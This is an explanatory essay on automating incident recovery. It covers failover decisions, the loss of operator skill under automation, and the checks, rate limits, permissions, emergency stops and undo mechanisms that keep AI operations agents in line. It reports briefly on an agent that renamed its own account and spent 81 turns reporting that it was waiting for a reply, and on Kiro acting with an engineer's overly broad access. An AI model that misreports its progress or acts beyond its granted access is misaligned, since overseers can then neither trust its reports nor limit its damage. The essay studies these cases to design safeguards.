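Counts of successes can make automated recovery look better than it is. Some of the fast failovers by Google's Decider, for example, may have been unnecessary. Orchestrator completed its failover on 21 October, so a count of completed failovers would record that night as a success.

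Even rough numbers would help a company decide whether to automate failover. GitHub's disruption lasted 1,451 minutes. Google's engineers needed at least 30 minutes for each manual failover. If GitHub's engineers would also have needed 30 minutes, automatic failover would have to handle about 48 genuine failures to save as much time as the disruption lasted.

GitHub could also have kept Orchestrator but made it wait a minute before moving databases between coasts. That would have avoided this failover, but made each genuine failure last a minute longer. The wait would have been worthwhile unless GitHub had more than 1,451 genuine failures of that kind for each incident like this one. If a minute of degraded service is only a tenth as bad as a minute with no service, this threshold falls to about 145 and the earlier one to about 5. It seems very unlikely that a company loses a whole data centre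 145 times for each false alarm, so the wait seems worthwhile, though it would not have prevented the failover if the disconnection had lasted 70 seconds. GitHub went further and decided to stop Orchestrator from promoting databases across regions at all.

### What data would settle the question

The dispute is about cases that designers did not foresee, so a company's overall failure rate would not settle it. Suppose a recovery program acts 10,000 times, including 20 times in cases its designers did not foresee, and does harm in five of those 20 and in no other cases. Its overall rate of harm is 0.05%, but its rate in unforeseen cases is 25%. Both figures are correct, so supporters of fixed procedures could quote the first and supporters of discretion the second.

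To calculate either, a company would have to log every occasion on which the program acted or decided not to act. For each one, the record would need to contain:

- the readings that triggered the decision, and whether they later proved right
- what the program changed, and whether the system then got better or worse
- whether a person stepped in, and how long the recovery took
- whether the case was one that the designers had planned for

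For the last item, reviewers should classify the case from the initial readings and the design documents before they learn the outcome, because people who know that a recovery went badly will be tempted to call the case unforeseeable. They should also count cases in which the program halted safely. These are the best evidence in the program's favour, and they are even less likely than successful repairs to appear in a public report.

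The log would still not show how the program compares with engineers. For failures where a short delay is harmless, a company could require an engineer's approval in a randomly chosen half of cases and compare the results. Before showing engineers what the program did, it could also have them write down what they would have done, though this would not test whether their plans would have worked.

Unforeseen cases are so rare that one company might wait years to collect enough of them. Companies could pool their records. They could also create faults on purpose, as GitHub decided to do more often after its outage. Deliberate faults produce results quickly, but only for failures that somebody has thought of. The engineers who choose the faults may well have the same blind spots as those who wrote the recovery program, so independent teams should choose some of the faults.

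## Whether people can still take over after routine work is automated

When automation failed at GitHub and AWS, engineers took over and eventually repaired the damage. Overrides, approval steps and rights to depart from a procedure all depend on somebody still being able to do this. That ability is least certain where automation works best, because the people who would take over get the least practice.

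### Bainbridge's argument

The classic statement of the problem is a five-page paper about process industries such as chemicals. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps whatever is left, which includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
2. Without the routine work, operators lose their skill. A practised operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often.
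3. Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process.
4. A takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so it needs more skill than ordinary work, from people who now have less.

Watching the automation doesn't keep operators ready to take over. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep paying effective attention to a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. The most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may therefore require the most spending on training.

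Loss of skill and loss of awareness need different remedies. An engineer who has forgotten how database replication works needs practice, while one who understands replication but doesn't know what the recovery program changed in the last ten minutes needs information. Most measurements since 1983 have been of skill.

### What pilots forget

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

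Airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the work to computers. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots with an average of 17,844 flying hours in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. Only two ever practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, a display that tells the pilot how to move the controls. Even so, the group's handling of the aircraft was mostly intact.

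The pilots had more trouble when they also had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight computer. None of the 16 kept in practice at this. They missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they flew by hand along a route that the computer was tracking, their average errors on missed altitudes were under 1,000 feet. The pilots also had trouble recognising three instrument failures that the researchers introduced with the warning system disabled.

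Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. The experiment therefore shows which skills were weak, but not that automation had weakened them. The 1971 result makes decay a likely explanation, because the researchers in that study had first trained their pilots to a known standard.

Some apparent cases of lost skill are due to missing training. In 2009 the automatic systems on Air France flight 447 detected faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the crew, who stalled the aircraft over the Atlantic. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* treats the crash as an example of skill degradation. But it quotes the accident report's finding that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, so they may never have had the skill.

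### Doctors with and without AI

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software to mark possible growths on the screen in late 2021. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%).

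A drop this large within three months is alarming, but the study was observational. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. However, the later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate slightly rather than lowered it.

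In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the patients with a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
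| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the study is too small to rule out a serious loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times the odds in the first, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop.

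The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when they took the final test, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors work unaided again. But an engineer whose recovery program fails is more like the Polish doctors, and has to take over without weeks of unaided work in which to regain the skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified no study besides the Polish one with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill this way.

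### Software engineers

Experiments on software engineers mostly measure how well they learn new skills rather than whether they forget old ones. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The developers with the assistant were not significantly faster. Anthropic reports that they averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and that the gap was largest on debugging, the skill closest to incident work.

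*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes other experiments with conflicting results. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, people who had used AI did about 0.42 standard deviations worse once it was gone. But Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised the unaided scores of their 211 participants by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Across the experiments, people who asked for explanations or hints generally kept their skills better than those who asked for finished answers. However, the participants chose how to use the AI, so the more capable ones may simply have asked better questions.

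There is much less data on people who respond to incidents. *Diviner* (2026) describes an AI system that investigates infrastructure faults. Incidents in which engineers used it took about 52% less time to mitigate, though the comparison was observational and the incidents may have differed. The figure measures how well engineers work with the AI, not what they could do without it. Ordinary performance records have the same limitation. As Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work but differ in the skill they have acquired.

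No published study appears to have tested how well incident responders work unaided before and after their employer automated the routine work. The case that they lose skill therefore rests on evidence from pilots and doctors. Diagnosing a software failure is more like navigating and recognizing faults, which are pilot skills that fade, than like handling the controls.

### Knowing what the system is doing now

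A skilled operator can still fail for lack of current information. GitHub's engineers were competent, but they needed about ten minutes to discover that their list of active databases contained only West Coast servers. NASA slides on cockpit automation treat lost awareness and atrophied skill as separate causes of accidents. They cite the crash of Asiana flight 214 as a case of lost awareness, in which the crew did not understand the situation until it was too late.

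Casner and colleagues measured attention by asking their pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about.

| Automation in use | Time spent on thoughts unrelated to the flight |
|---|---|
| Autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle | 20.0% |
| Flight director and automatic throttle | 11.7% |
| None of these | 6.9% |

Pilots' mind wandering was associated with their performance on the mental tasks, which suggests that pilots who stay engaged while the automation works also retain more skill. It did not lead to measurably worse handling of the aircraft.

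Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it, as Bainbridge warned. Suppose a program at the online bookshop restarts a service whenever the service runs short of memory. As a fault grows, the restarts go from once a day to once an hour to every two minutes, and customers notice nothing. When restarting no longer helps, the engineer gets a page about a failure that looks sudden, although the fault has been growing for weeks. An alert about the rising number of restarts would have given the engineer time to investigate.

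AI agents can help people take over. The handover notes from Google's AI Operator may replace part of the half-hour that plant operators used to spend catching up. But an engineer who starts from an agent's mistaken theory may well believe it, as new engineers at Anthropic tended to. A safer handover would list the readings and every change the agent made, and only then give the agent's theory.

Some failures happen too fast for a person to take over. Bainbridge concluded that nobody should build a plant if such a failure would have unacceptable consequences and no automatic system can respond to it reliably.

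### When every car asks at once

Even when people have the skill and information to take over, there may be too few of them. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, including the traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person for confirmation before going ahead. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and their requests came in a spike. The backlog delayed responses, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

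City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three vehicles obstructed emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. Waymo declined to disclose how many remote staff it had for each vehicle.

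A model with invented numbers shows how quickly spare staff capacity can disappear. A company has 1,000 cars and ten remote staff, each of whom can answer 120 requests an hour. On a normal day each car asks for help once every five hours, which makes 200 requests an hour and keeps the staff busy a sixth of the time. In a power cut, each moving car asks three times an hour, and the staff can answer only 1,200 of the 3,000 requests. The queue grows until about 600 cars are waiting, when the 400 still moving make 1,200 requests an hour, as many as the staff can answer. Each car then waits about half an hour for help.

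Better training would help only a little. If the staff worked 50% faster, about 400 cars would still be stuck at any time, for 13 minutes each. The company would need 25 people to avoid a queue, and most of them would have nothing to do on other days.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its main remedy is to give the cars information about power cuts so that they request confirmation less often. This makes sense for dark traffic lights, which the cars can already handle, but it does not provide more help in an emergency that the cars handle badly.

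The same problem could affect AI operations agents that call an engineer when they are stuck. A company might have one engineer supervise 50 agents because each rarely needs help. A shared fault, like the one behind the AWS outage of October 2025, could then leave all 50 stuck at once.

### Google's case against preserving manual skill

Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that companies should stop trying to preserve manual repair skills artificially as AI takes over low-level repairs. They consider this counterproductive because such skills don't scale. They want engineers to set limits on what AI agents can do, check the data used to evaluate them, and govern their behaviour.

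An engineer who spends a day rehearsing failover commands could instead spend it writing a check that blocks unsafe failovers for every team. Companies can also preserve engineers' knowledge without regular practice by writing it down. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a network-operations system whose playbooks record what only senior engineers used to know.

The argument works better for carrying out repairs than for diagnosing faults. Engineers don't need to stay good at typing the commands for a failover that a program completes in 30 seconds. But Google's design still relies on people in the hard cases of Bainbridge's fourth step. Engineers have to diagnose the fault whenever AI Operator cannot find the cause. If the risk is high or the live service is behaving abnormally, the system that executes AI Operator's repairs no longer lets it act alone and asks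 an engineer for approval. An emergency control can also stop every agent during a catastrophic outage, and engineers would then have to manage without them.

Google also needs skilled responders to verify the "Golden" repairs it tests its agents against. If engineers handle fewer incidents, they will produce fewer new examples and may become worse at judging an agent's repairs.

Incident responders have warned of the same loss. Budichenko's conference slides, *AI Agents for Incident Response*, assert that senior engineers have lost skills through over-reliance, that junior engineers never acquired them, and that people approve AI suggestions without checking them. The slides give no measurements to support these claims. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, makes the more testable prediction that the average time to resolve an incident will fall,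 but complex incidents will take much longer because responders will have lost touch with their systems.

Average recovery time could easily fall while complex incidents take longer to resolve. Suppose a company has 95 routine incidents a year that take an hour each and five complex ones that take four hours each, for an average of 69 minutes. AI cuts the routine ones to ten minutes, but the complex ones double to eight hours. The average falls by about 51%, to 33.5 minutes, and a manager who saw only that figure would think recovery had greatly improved. Faster recovery in most incidents, which the *Diviner* data suggest, is therefore not evidence against Kalache's prediction.

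Kalache has no data yet either, and works for Rootly, which has helped develop incident simulations of the kind the article recommends. But *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) gives the concern indirect support, citing earlier research in which gaps in operational knowledge were a leading cause of delayed repairs. Google seems right that engineers should stop practising repairs that programs do reliably, but wrong if it expects them to stay good at diagnosis without practice.

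### Drills, injected faults and manual shifts

Aviation relies on simulators because real emergencies are too rare for pilots to learn from. Modern jet engines shut down in flight less than once per 100,000 operating hours, according to Kalache. A pilot who flies 17,844 hours in twin-engine aircraft therefore has at least a 70% chance of never experiencing a shutdown. US airline captains must complete recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months.

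Software companies can run similar drills. In one that Rootly developed with Uptime Labs, engineers investigate a simulated failure at an online shop while language models play the chief executive and customer support. The drill gives engineers practice in coordination as well as diagnosis, but Kalache reports no results from it.

Drills need to exercise the skills that fade. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes turned the autopilot off to keep their skills sharp, but they left the flight director on, and none practised navigating without the computer. They were practising hand-flying, which lasts reasonably well anyway. The software equivalent would be rehearsing a failover from a runbook every month but never practising diagnosing faults. Drills can also be too small. GitHub's daily restoration tests, for example, never covered a whole group of databases.

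Bainbridge recognised that nobody can simulate an unknown fault and recommended teaching general strategies instead, but trainers can still use faults that the trainees have never seen. The maritime students' improvement in the simulated storm after emergency training is encouraging, but every group received the training, so some of the improvement may have come from repeating the exercise.

Deliberately injecting faults into a running system, often called chaos engineering, gives more realistic practice. It trains people only if they don't know what the fault is and the automation doesn't repair it first. If an agent fixes everything in 40 seconds, the exercise is a good test of the agent but teaches the engineers very little. The evidence that chaos engineering benefits people is poor. In a Catchpoint survey (418 responses, according to Business Wire), teams that regularly ran such experiments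 were more tolerant of planned failures. But tolerance is not a measure of skill, and Catchpoint could not tell whether the experiments or the tolerance came first.

The third remedy is to return some real work to people. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. Suppose eight engineers share 240 incidents a year, or 30 each, and an agent then takes over 216 of them, leaving three for each engineer. If the company gives back 36 routine incidents, chosen because a delay would do little harm, each engineer handles seven or eight. If a person takes 40 minutes longer than the agent on each one, this adds 24 hours of recovery time a year. That delay is acceptable for a slow internal report but not for a payment system.

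An easier version is to let the agent investigate but hide its conclusion until the engineer has written down their own. The experiments on hints and finished answers suggest this would preserve more skill, though nobody seems to have tested it on responders. It would also keep responders informed about the system's current state, which an occasional drill cannot do. None of these remedies adds staff for when 1,000 cars need help at the same time.

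### How to find out

A company could test skill directly by randomly assigning its on-call engineers to two groups for a year. One group would leave all routine incidents to the automation, and the other would handle a share of them by hand. At the start and end of the year, both groups would handle the same simulated incidents, with the automation switched off and faults they had not met before.

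To test whether poor performance comes from lack of skill or lack of awareness, the researchers would give half of each group a full briefing on the system's current state. If the briefing removed the difference between practised and unpractised engineers, better handovers would be enough, but if unpractised engineers still did badly, they would need practice. A final exercise could start several incidents at once to find out how many the team can handle before a queue forms.

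Kalache's prediction needs a different test because automation leaves engineers with the harder incidents. The company could run its current agent on records of incidents that predate it and pick out the ones it fails to solve. The time engineers took to resolve those incidents would be a fairer baseline for the ones the agent hands over now. The comparison would still be imperfect, since the software will have changed and the old records may lack information that the agent could have collected live. The company could also study periods when the agent is unavailable and engineers have to handle ordinary incidents alone, much as the Polish doctors did.

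## What has to be built in when no person carries out the steps

The engineer at the online bookshop did several useful things that weren't in the runbook, such as loading the shop on a phone to check the alarm. A recovery program does none of them unless somebody builds them in. Its designers therefore have to work out what a competent person does without being told and find a substitute for each of those actions.

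| What a person does untold | Example | Engineered substitute | What the substitute can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that the alarm is real | Loads the shop on a phone | Measurements from a second, independent position | A fault that misleads every position |
| Rechecks before acting | Looks again at how far behind the standby is | Conditions tested at the moment of action, and dry runs | Conditions that nobody wrote down |
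| Notices harm | Sees last year's price on a test order | Health measurements before and after each change | Harm that no measurement covers |
| Stops | Keeps the shop shut | Automatic stop conditions and an emergency stop | Cases in which stopping does the harm |
| Limits the damage | Tries a change on one server first | Limits on rate and scope | Harmful actions within the limits |
| Calls for help | Phones a colleague | Handover to a person, with the state explained | Errors made with confidence |
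| Finds another way | Has staff enter the missing orders by hand | Undo, and a manual path that does not depend on the failed system | Repairs that need tools nobody provided |

### Conditions tested at the moment of action

AWS's DNS automation checked that its plan was new enough, but the result was out of date by the time the automation changed the records. The remedy is to make the check part of the change. To install plan 105, for example, a program sends the database a single request to install it only if the plan now in place has a lower number. The database compares the numbers and writes the plan in one operation, so no other program can act in between. If plan 110 is already in place, the request fails, however long the program was delayed.

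The bookshop could protect its old primary in the same way, by letting the program wipe the disk only if every order on it also exists elsewhere, a condition that would have saved the missing orders.

Google puts such checks in a separate program, so that its AI agents cannot skip them. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, an agent must send any request to change a live system to this program, called Actus, which turns the request into a definite plan. Actus then confirms that the plan relates to an open incident and looks for conflicts with other actions in progress. If the plan would move traffic away from a site, Actus also checks that enough capacity is available.

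Actus also does a dry run, which predicts what a command would change without changing anything. For the bookshop's last step, a dry run could list the disk and the number of orders that exist nowhere else. Dry runs are good at catching a command aimed at the wrong machine, but much less useful for predicting how a busy system will react ten minutes later.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no figures for how often these checks stop a harmful repair, or a good one.

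### Limits on rate and scope

A cap on how much a program may change can limit the damage from a mistake that every check has missed. The right cap usually depends on the state of the system. If n equal servers are running at a fraction u of their capacity, a program can remove at most n(1 − u) of them without overloading the rest. With ten servers, it can remove five at 50% load, two at 80% and none at 95%. A fixed cap of two would be needlessly strict at 50% load and would overload the remaining servers at 95%.

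Limits also have to cover the agents' combined actions. If 50 agents may each remove one server a minute, together they can remove 50 a minute without any of them exceeding its own limit. Google therefore enforces global rate limits on both people and agents. It also uses circuit breakers, which cut off an agent that gets stuck in a loop or consumes too many resources.

Permissions partly determine an agent's scope. Google gives each agent its own identity and grants access only when the agent needs it, instead of letting the agent use a developer's standing permissions. This rule addresses the problem Amazon described after the Cost Explorer outage, when Kiro acted with an engineer's unexpectedly broad access.

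*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes a stricter limit, under which agents can express a repair only as a combination of seven types of action. A small trusted program validates each proposal before running it. If the program rejects a proposal, it reports which rule was broken, and the agent may try up to three times. Nobody has to trust the agent, though it can still choose a permitted action that does not help.

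The underlying system can limit the damage too. In *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a pilot study of agents that configure networks, better tools made the agents more reliable but did not change how often they harmed other customers' networks. The separation between customers' networks contained the damage. The tests with faults had only four runs for each kind of tool, so the study supports building in separation but does not measure how much it helps.

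### Noticing harm, stopping and handing over

A program also needs a rule for deciding whether its repair has worked. Stratus, the research agent that did well in the SREGym benchmark, stops when three tests pass: the alert has cleared, users' requests succeed and the system's components are running normally (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025, *STRATUS*). Each test is weak alone. An alert, for example, can clear because the monitoring has failed. Even together, the tests can miss wrong output, such as the bookshop selling at last year's prices.

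Agents often fail to act on available evidence of a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Most of the tasks involved answering questions rather than repairing systems, and a language model classified the failures, so the percentages may not apply to incident recovery.

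Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A simple limit on time without progress would have stopped it. Wang and colleagues favour adding an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents have not used.

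The example also shows why a handover should begin with a record of what the agent did. An engineer relying on the agent's own report would have gone looking for Alex Turner, while the command log would have shown the renamed account and the misdirected message. Google keeps both the agent's reasoning and a trace of what its tools did.

In an emergency, Google engineers can use a "Red Button" to pause every action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act without approval. The button is useful only if engineers can still reach it when other systems are failing.

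### Facebook's lost way in

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers lost access to their own systems when a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected the company's entire backbone, the network linking its data centres. The command was meant to assess the backbone's capacity. Facebook had an audit tool that should have blocked it, but a bug prevented the tool from doing so, according to BTW Media. Software that guards against dangerous commands therefore needs regular testing with the kinds of commands it is meant to block.

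Meta's *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (2021) describes how an automatic health check made Facebook's DNS servers unreachable. These servers tell other computers where to find the company's services. When the locations that housed them lost their connection to the backbone, they failed the check and stopped advertising their routes to the internet, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they still worked.

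The engineers could not get into the data centres over the normal network, and the loss of DNS broke many of the tools they used to investigate outages. The out-of-band network, a separate connection for such emergencies, was also down, so Facebook had to send people to the buildings. According to @Scale's *Overview of Monitoring at Meta*, the outage lasted more than six hours, and responders could not use any internal system, including monitoring.

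The Canadian telecoms company Rogers had the same weakness. The Internet Society describes an outage in which Rogers's out-of-band network turned out to depend on the production network, so engineers again had to travel to the equipment. Beecher (2021), in *Facebook post-mortems*, a discussion among network operators, says that a connection that depends in any way on the main network is not out-of-band.

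The rule can be hard to follow because the dependence may be indirect. Suppose the bookshop's restore tool requires engineers to log in, and the login service looks up their passwords in the database, which is what they need to restore. Each dependence seems reasonable, but together they form a loop. A company can find such loops by listing what each recovery tool needs, then what each of those things needs, and so on. Meta now has software that does this, according to @Scale (2026), Meta's engineering conference series. Lists go out of date, so a company should also cut off the main network in a drill and see whether anybody can still get in.

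Attackers could also use an independent way in. Physical security has a drawback too, because it can slow recovery. ThousandEyes' *4 reasons facebook went down so badly last week* lists on-site security procedures among the things that prolonged the outage.

### When the safe state is not safe

Facebook's DNS locations detected a problem and withdrew, as many engineers would recommend. ThousandEyes points out that this works well when a few sites fail, because users' requests go to the next nearest site. With 20 sites, one withdrawal adds about 5% to the work of each of the others, but there is no service if they all withdraw.

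Each site decides alone whether to withdraw. Designers could let a site withdraw only if others are still working, but a site that has lost its network may be unable to check whether they are. Designers could instead forbid a few sites to withdraw and accept that those sites will sometimes give useless answers. This would probably not have kept Facebook running in 2021, since the data centres were unreachable, but the engineers might have kept more of their tools.

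Stopping is safe when something else can take over the work or when the work can wait, as when a bookshop closes for an hour. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and the overheating reactor at Fukushima could not wait for water. Pulling over can also be unsafe, as it was when Cruise's car did so with a woman beneath it. Waiting for confirmation at a traffic light that had lost power was sensible for one Waymo car, but not for many at once.

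"If in doubt, stop" is an incomplete instruction. The designer also has to specify what happens to the people who depend on the system while it is stopped, how long they can wait, and what happens if every copy stops at the same time. Where no state is safe for long, the program has to keep the essential function going while it calls for help.

### Rewind, repair, replay

People can experiment more safely when they can reverse their mistakes, which is why the earlier decision model strongly favoured discretion when actions were reversible. Brown and Patterson (2003) presented the classic design for giving operators this ability in *Undo for Operators*, and built it for an e-mail server.

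Suppose an administrator sets up a spam filter badly, and the server spends two hours rejecting legitimate mail. Restoring last night's backup would lose everything that arrived today. Brown and Patterson's system works in three steps:

1. **Rewind.** The system restores the server's disks to a copy made before the mistake.
2. **Repair.** The administrator corrects the filter, or changes anything else.
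3. **Replay.** The system repeats everything users and outside mail servers have asked for since then, so the corrected filter now handles the lost mail properly.

Replay works because the system records requests before they reach the mail server. For instance, it stores the instruction to deliver a message to Anna rather than what the faulty server did with it.

Brown and Patterson deliberately put no limits on the repair step. They argue that the hardest problems are often ones nobody has seen before, so a tool that allowed only known repairs would fail when operators needed it most. *Rebooting Microreboot*, by contrast, permits only seven actions. Both designs are reasonable because they depend on different protections. Copying the whole disk makes almost any repair to the server reversible, while a short list of actions is easier to check in advance. An agent with a short list but no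 full copy is safer than one with neither, but it cannot invent unusual repairs, which were the reason for giving it discretion.

The overhead of undo was acceptable. In tests simulating 10,000 users, it added 0.06 seconds to the shortest sessions and 0.48 seconds to a typical session for reading mail. A 120-gigabyte disk, a large one in 2003, could hold about three weeks of records. Replay was slower than Brown and Patterson had hoped. The system replayed 8.8 requests a second, while new ones arrived at 6.7 a second at peak load, so it needed 23 minutes to replay half an hour of peak traffic. If all the new requests also had to wait in the queue, it would need 30 × 6.7/(8.8 − 6.7), or about 96 minutes, to catch up. A system that relies on undo therefore needs enough spare capacity to replay old requests while new ones arrive.

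These tests measured the tool but not the administrators. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later evaluated the tool with human participants and found benefits for dependability as well as behaviour that needed improvement.

### What cannot be undone

Rewinding the server cannot undo effects outside the system. If a user has already read a message that the corrected filter then removes, Brown and Patterson's system can only compensate by leaving a note that explains what happened.

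A rewind also cannot fully undo most actions that affect other people. The bookshop can refund a wrong payment, but the customer may have missed the rent in the meantime. It can replace a leaked password, but it cannot take back what somebody copied while the password still worked. A rewind also cannot return a parcel that is already on a lorry, or restore a destroyed encryption key or a deleted file that had no other copy.

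Designers can make some of these actions reversible by delaying or replacing them. When the mail server rejects a message, Brown and Patterson's system immediately notifies the sender that delivery has failed but will be retried, and delays the final rejection, typically for four hours. During that time the administrator can fix the server and deliver the message. Instead of deleting a file, Stratus moves it to a backup disk. The bookshop could keep the old primary's disk for a week before wiping it.

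When an ordinary program repeats a payment request, it can attach the same reference number as before so that the bank ignores the duplicate. Wang and colleagues point out that an AI agent restored to an earlier state can pay twice, because the language model writes the request from scratch and the new version may not match the old one. Ordinary software outside the agent should therefore keep the record of payments already made.

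Undo also doesn't help when the agent's plan is wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 95 runs and found that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

### The rule in Stratus

Stratus applies undo to an agent's repairs. Chen and colleagues give the system a severity score,

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L,

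where A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service commitments, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the w's are weights. Before a repair, Stratus records the state and its score. It then runs at most 20 commands and calculates the score again. If the score is no higher than before, it keeps the changes. If the score has risen or the system has crashed, it reverses them in the opposite order.

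In one example, a repair starts at a severity of 15, rises to 22 while the agent restarts the software, and ends at 11, so Stratus keeps it. In another, the agent installs a faulty version and severity rises from 15 to 24 to 30, so Stratus undoes the repair and returns the system to 15. Because Stratus undoes any repair that ends at a higher severity than it began, severity between repairs never exceeds its starting value.

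This guarantee covers only the states between repairs, but customers also experience the 30 while it lasts. It requires a perfect undo, which Chen and colleagues admit is difficult for an application's own data and for interactions with outside systems. It also assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time. The score does not count wrong prices or missing orders, so a repair that loses orders but clears an alert would pass.

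Within those limits, undo made a large difference when Chen and colleagues tested three versions of Stratus on 13 problems from the AIOpsLab benchmark. All three versions used GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts, without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts, with undo | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

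Retrying helped little unless the agent first cleaned up after its failed attempt. This result comes from only 13 problems in emulated clouds, where a failed attempt could not damage real customers' data. The model was also much weaker than today's, and a stronger one may need fewer attempts.

### Testing and rationing repairs

Several designs from 2026 try to prevent the bad repair instead of reversing it. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, present GuardedAct, which first tries each repair in a simplified copy of the system. The copy replays the last five minutes of measurements and predicts which other services the repair would slow down or break. GuardedAct then calculates a confidence score,

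RC = 1 − (B/B_max)(1 − r),

where B is the predicted damage, B_max is the largest predicted damage among the repairs under consideration, and r is how easily people can reverse that type of action, from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for restoring an earlier configuration. GuardedAct runs the repair if RC is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person.

Cai and colleagues injected five kinds of fault into one test application, 100 times each.

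| Method | Recovered within five minutes | Healthy services harmed | Actions sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Language model limited to five types of action | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35% |

More than half of the reduction in harm came from the short list of actions, which is the easiest protection to build. The comparison favours GuardedAct, since only it could pass difficult cases to people. But if people had taken over a random 35% of the third method's actions and done no harm, its harm figure would have fallen only to about 9%, so the simulation and the score do seem to help.

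The formula is flawed, though, because a repair's RC depends on which other repairs are proposed. Suppose the only proposal is a restart with a predicted damage of 2. B equals B_max, so RC is 0.10 and GuardedAct refers the decision to a person. If the proposals also include a repair with a predicted damage of 5, the restart's RC rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, and GuardedAct runs it automatically even though it is no safer. A fixed value for B_max would avoid this.

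The copy's accuracy is also limited by its map of which services depend on which. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a repair aimed at the wrong service can look harmless in the simulation and go ahead.

In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a program that assesses the risk of each repair without first running it in a copy of the system. The program estimates how far the repair's effects would spread, how likely it is that somebody could reverse it, and how uncertain the prediction is, and it rejects a repair that falls outside the limit on any of these. Restarting a database and clearing a cache might each have a 70% chance of working, for example, but the restart would affect far more services and be much harder to reverse. The program measures uncertainty by how much five separately trained predictors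 disagree. It can also wait for more evidence, call a person or deliberately do nothing.

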